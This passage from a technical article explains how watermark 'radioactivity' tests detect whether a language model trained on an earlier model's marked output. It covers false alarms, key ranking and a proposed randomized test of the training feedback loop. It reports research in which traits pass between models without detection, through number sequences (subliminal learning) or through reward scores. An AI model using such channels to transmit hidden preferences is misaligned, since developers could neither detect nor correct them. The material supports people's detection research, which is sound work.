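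Chang and colleagues developed a more sensitive test for people who can see only a model's output. They use a small model to compute how its weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. They remove the directions of change shared by unmarked models, then check whether the remaining change for the suspect model's text is in the same direction as the change for text written with the true key. Across 1,200 models fine-tuned on marked solutions to mathematics problems, the test detected 79% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 29% for the earlier test. Those results are for a watermark that depends on one preceding token. When the watermark depended on three, the two tests' detection rates fell to 45% and about 1%, respectively.

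Detection again depended heavily on the share of marked text. With three preceding tokens, the new test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training examples were marked, and its detection rate exceeded 90% only when 75% were. It was also close to chance on ordinary chat, even for models that had learned from marked mathematics. A developer whose text makes up a few per cent of a web corpus would probably learn nothing from this test.

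### False alarms from a single key

The binomial calculation is right on average over all keys, but a developer uses only one. Some word sequences are far more common than others, and many of the common ones may happen to be green under that key. Fernandez and colleagues warn that this can move the green share of ordinary text from 0.5 to, for example, 0.505. This is the same shift as in the calculation above, so 250,000 predictions could give z = 5 for a model trained on no marked text, and using more tokens would make this false positive look more certain.

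To correct this, they try 50 keys on unmarked text and choose one whose p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Kirchenbauer and colleagues instead run the test with the true key and up to a million keys that nobody has used. The p-value is R/M, where R is the rank of the true key's score among all M keys. With 999 unused keys, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Ranking keeps false alarms at the intended rate across many randomly chosen keys, but an individual key can still be prone to them. In the pretraining experiments, one of the two keys scored higher than the other even in models that had seen no marked text, at least when training started from an existing model. A company that kept such a key for years could get the same false alarm from every successor. Testing a model trained before the company began using the key would reveal the problem.

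Some types of watermark can also cause false alarms. One scheme, WaterMax, writes several ordinary drafts of each passage and keeps the one with the most green tokens. A model with a similar style tends to predict the same words even if it never trained on them. Fernandez and colleagues got a p-value of 10⁻⁶ for such an unexposed model with WaterMax, compared with 0.93 with an ordinary green-list watermark.

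### Influence without a watermark

A negative test does not rule out feedback, because a model can influence its successor without passing on any of its text. Many developers use one model to score another's answers, then train the second to earn higher scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores alone can transmit a preference. The scoring model added a small bonus to good answers with a chosen feature, such as a formatting convention or a way of solving a problem, and subtracted the same amount from answers with the alternative. The model being trained wrote every answer itself and received only the scores.

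The preferences passed to the learner anyway. In experiments with one feature at a time, the share of correct answers that had the chosen feature rose by 6 to 65 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. In the running example, this route from one model to the next bypasses the corpus, so a text watermark cannot detect it.

A trait can also pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on these numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect generally disappeared when the two models did not start from the same base model, so it is a greater concern for developers who repeatedly tune one base model than for those who train each version from scratch. A watermark might reveal that a developer had used such data,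 but detecting the trait would require a separate test of the second model's preferences.

People who imitate a chatbot's wording also pass it on without the watermark.

### What a trace proves

A trace that survives comparison with unused keys is strong evidence that marked text helped train the later model. In the running example, it shows that something passed from θ to c and on to the next θ, but it does not measure the loop gain.

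The p-value is a particularly poor guide to the strength of feedback, because it depends on how much text the tester scores. For a model with a green share of 50.5%, 250,000 predictions give a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a million give about 10⁻²³, though the feedback is the same. The p-value also depends on training settings. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that raising the learning rate tenfold lowered it from about 10⁻³² to 10⁻⁵⁸ with the same marked text.

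The size of the shift is a better measure, but it measures only how well the watermark survives. The feedback loop can affect a word's rate very differently. If editors rewrite most of a model's sentences but keep its characteristic adjectives, the watermark disappears because it depends on exact sequences of tokens, while b for the adjectives remains high. If a developer instead tunes every version to use those adjectives at a fixed rate, their gain is zero, but the successor may still carry a clear watermark.

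If the developer marks all its text with one key, a trace can't show how the text reached the next model. That model may have learned from web pages, stored chats or synthetic data that the developer generated on purpose. Separate keys for the chat service and for synthetic data would distinguish some of these routes.

### A test of the whole loop

A full test needs two kinds of mark, both of which the developer assigns at random. Watermark keys identify the developer's text at each stage and show whether the next model learned from it. Harmless markers, such as one of two interchangeable phrases, let the developer track their rates around the loop in the same units as the running example.

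Little evidence suggests that such marks would harm the model. *TextSeal* (2026) found that models trained on watermarked solutions to math problems did about as well as models trained on unmarked ones. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) edited text slightly, preserving its meaning, so that randomly chosen pairs of words occurred together more often. They detected these pairs in the output of fine-tuned models (p < 0.01), even when the marked data made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens.

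Suppose the developer divides its model's output into 400 topics and draws half of them at random. In those topics, it raises the rate of a chosen phrase by 100 occurrences per million words and leaves the other topics alone. It then compares the two groups of topics at each stage. The results might be:

| Stage | Extra occurrences per million words in marked topics |
|---|---|
| Deployed model | 100 |
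| New pages in the crawl | 12 |
| Corpus after filtering | 8 |
| Next model | 6 |

These numbers give b = 8/100 = 0.08, a = 6/8 = 0.75 and g = 0.06. Filtering removed a third of the effect. The developer could use many phrases, drawing a new half of the topics for each, so that the result does not depend on one unusual phrase. Topics still influence one another, so the comparison may understate the gain.

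The estimate of *a* assumes that the phrase reaches the next model only through the corpus, so the developer has to look for it in fine-tuning data too. The test also doesn't detect preferences that pass through scores, because the markers are not in the old model's weights. Randomly chosen bonuses like those of Li and colleagues could test that route separately.

The developer could randomly assign each topic one of 20 watermark keys and keep at least 999 others unused. It would use the 20 keys to estimate how much of the crawl its model generated, then repeat the estimate after filtering. Both estimates would be too low because short or heavily edited pages would escape detection. Checking each page against 20 keys also gives 20 chances of a false alarm, so the developer would need a stricter threshold.

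The developer then runs the radioactivity test on the new model, topic by topic. For each topic, the developer compares the green share under the assigned key with the share under the unused keys, then subtracts the same difference for an older model trained before the marking began. The subtraction removes much of the accidental fit between a key and ordinary language, and averaging over keys removes more. If accidental shifts have a standard deviation of 0.005, their average over 20 keys has a standard deviation of about 0.001.

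Using hundreds of keys would reduce that error further but weaken each trace. Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided a fixed amount of marked text among different numbers of keys. After two passes, a model trained with a given key scored higher than one trained without it in every comparison with 2 keys, but in only 65% of comparisons with 16. The result for 2 keys rests on four measurements, but the decline is plausible because each key covers less text when there are more keys. Two keys can also favour different tokens after the same pair, so their effects may partly cancel.

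If the test finds no trace, the developer needs to know whether it was sensitive enough to detect one. To check, the developer can add text marked with additional keys to the corpus in known amounts, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of all tokens. If the new model shows a trace of the 0.1% sample but not of the text from the web, and the two kinds of text are otherwise similar, then the web text influenced the model less than the 0.1% sample did. If even the 1% sample leaves no trace, the test was too weak to show whether the web text influenced the model.
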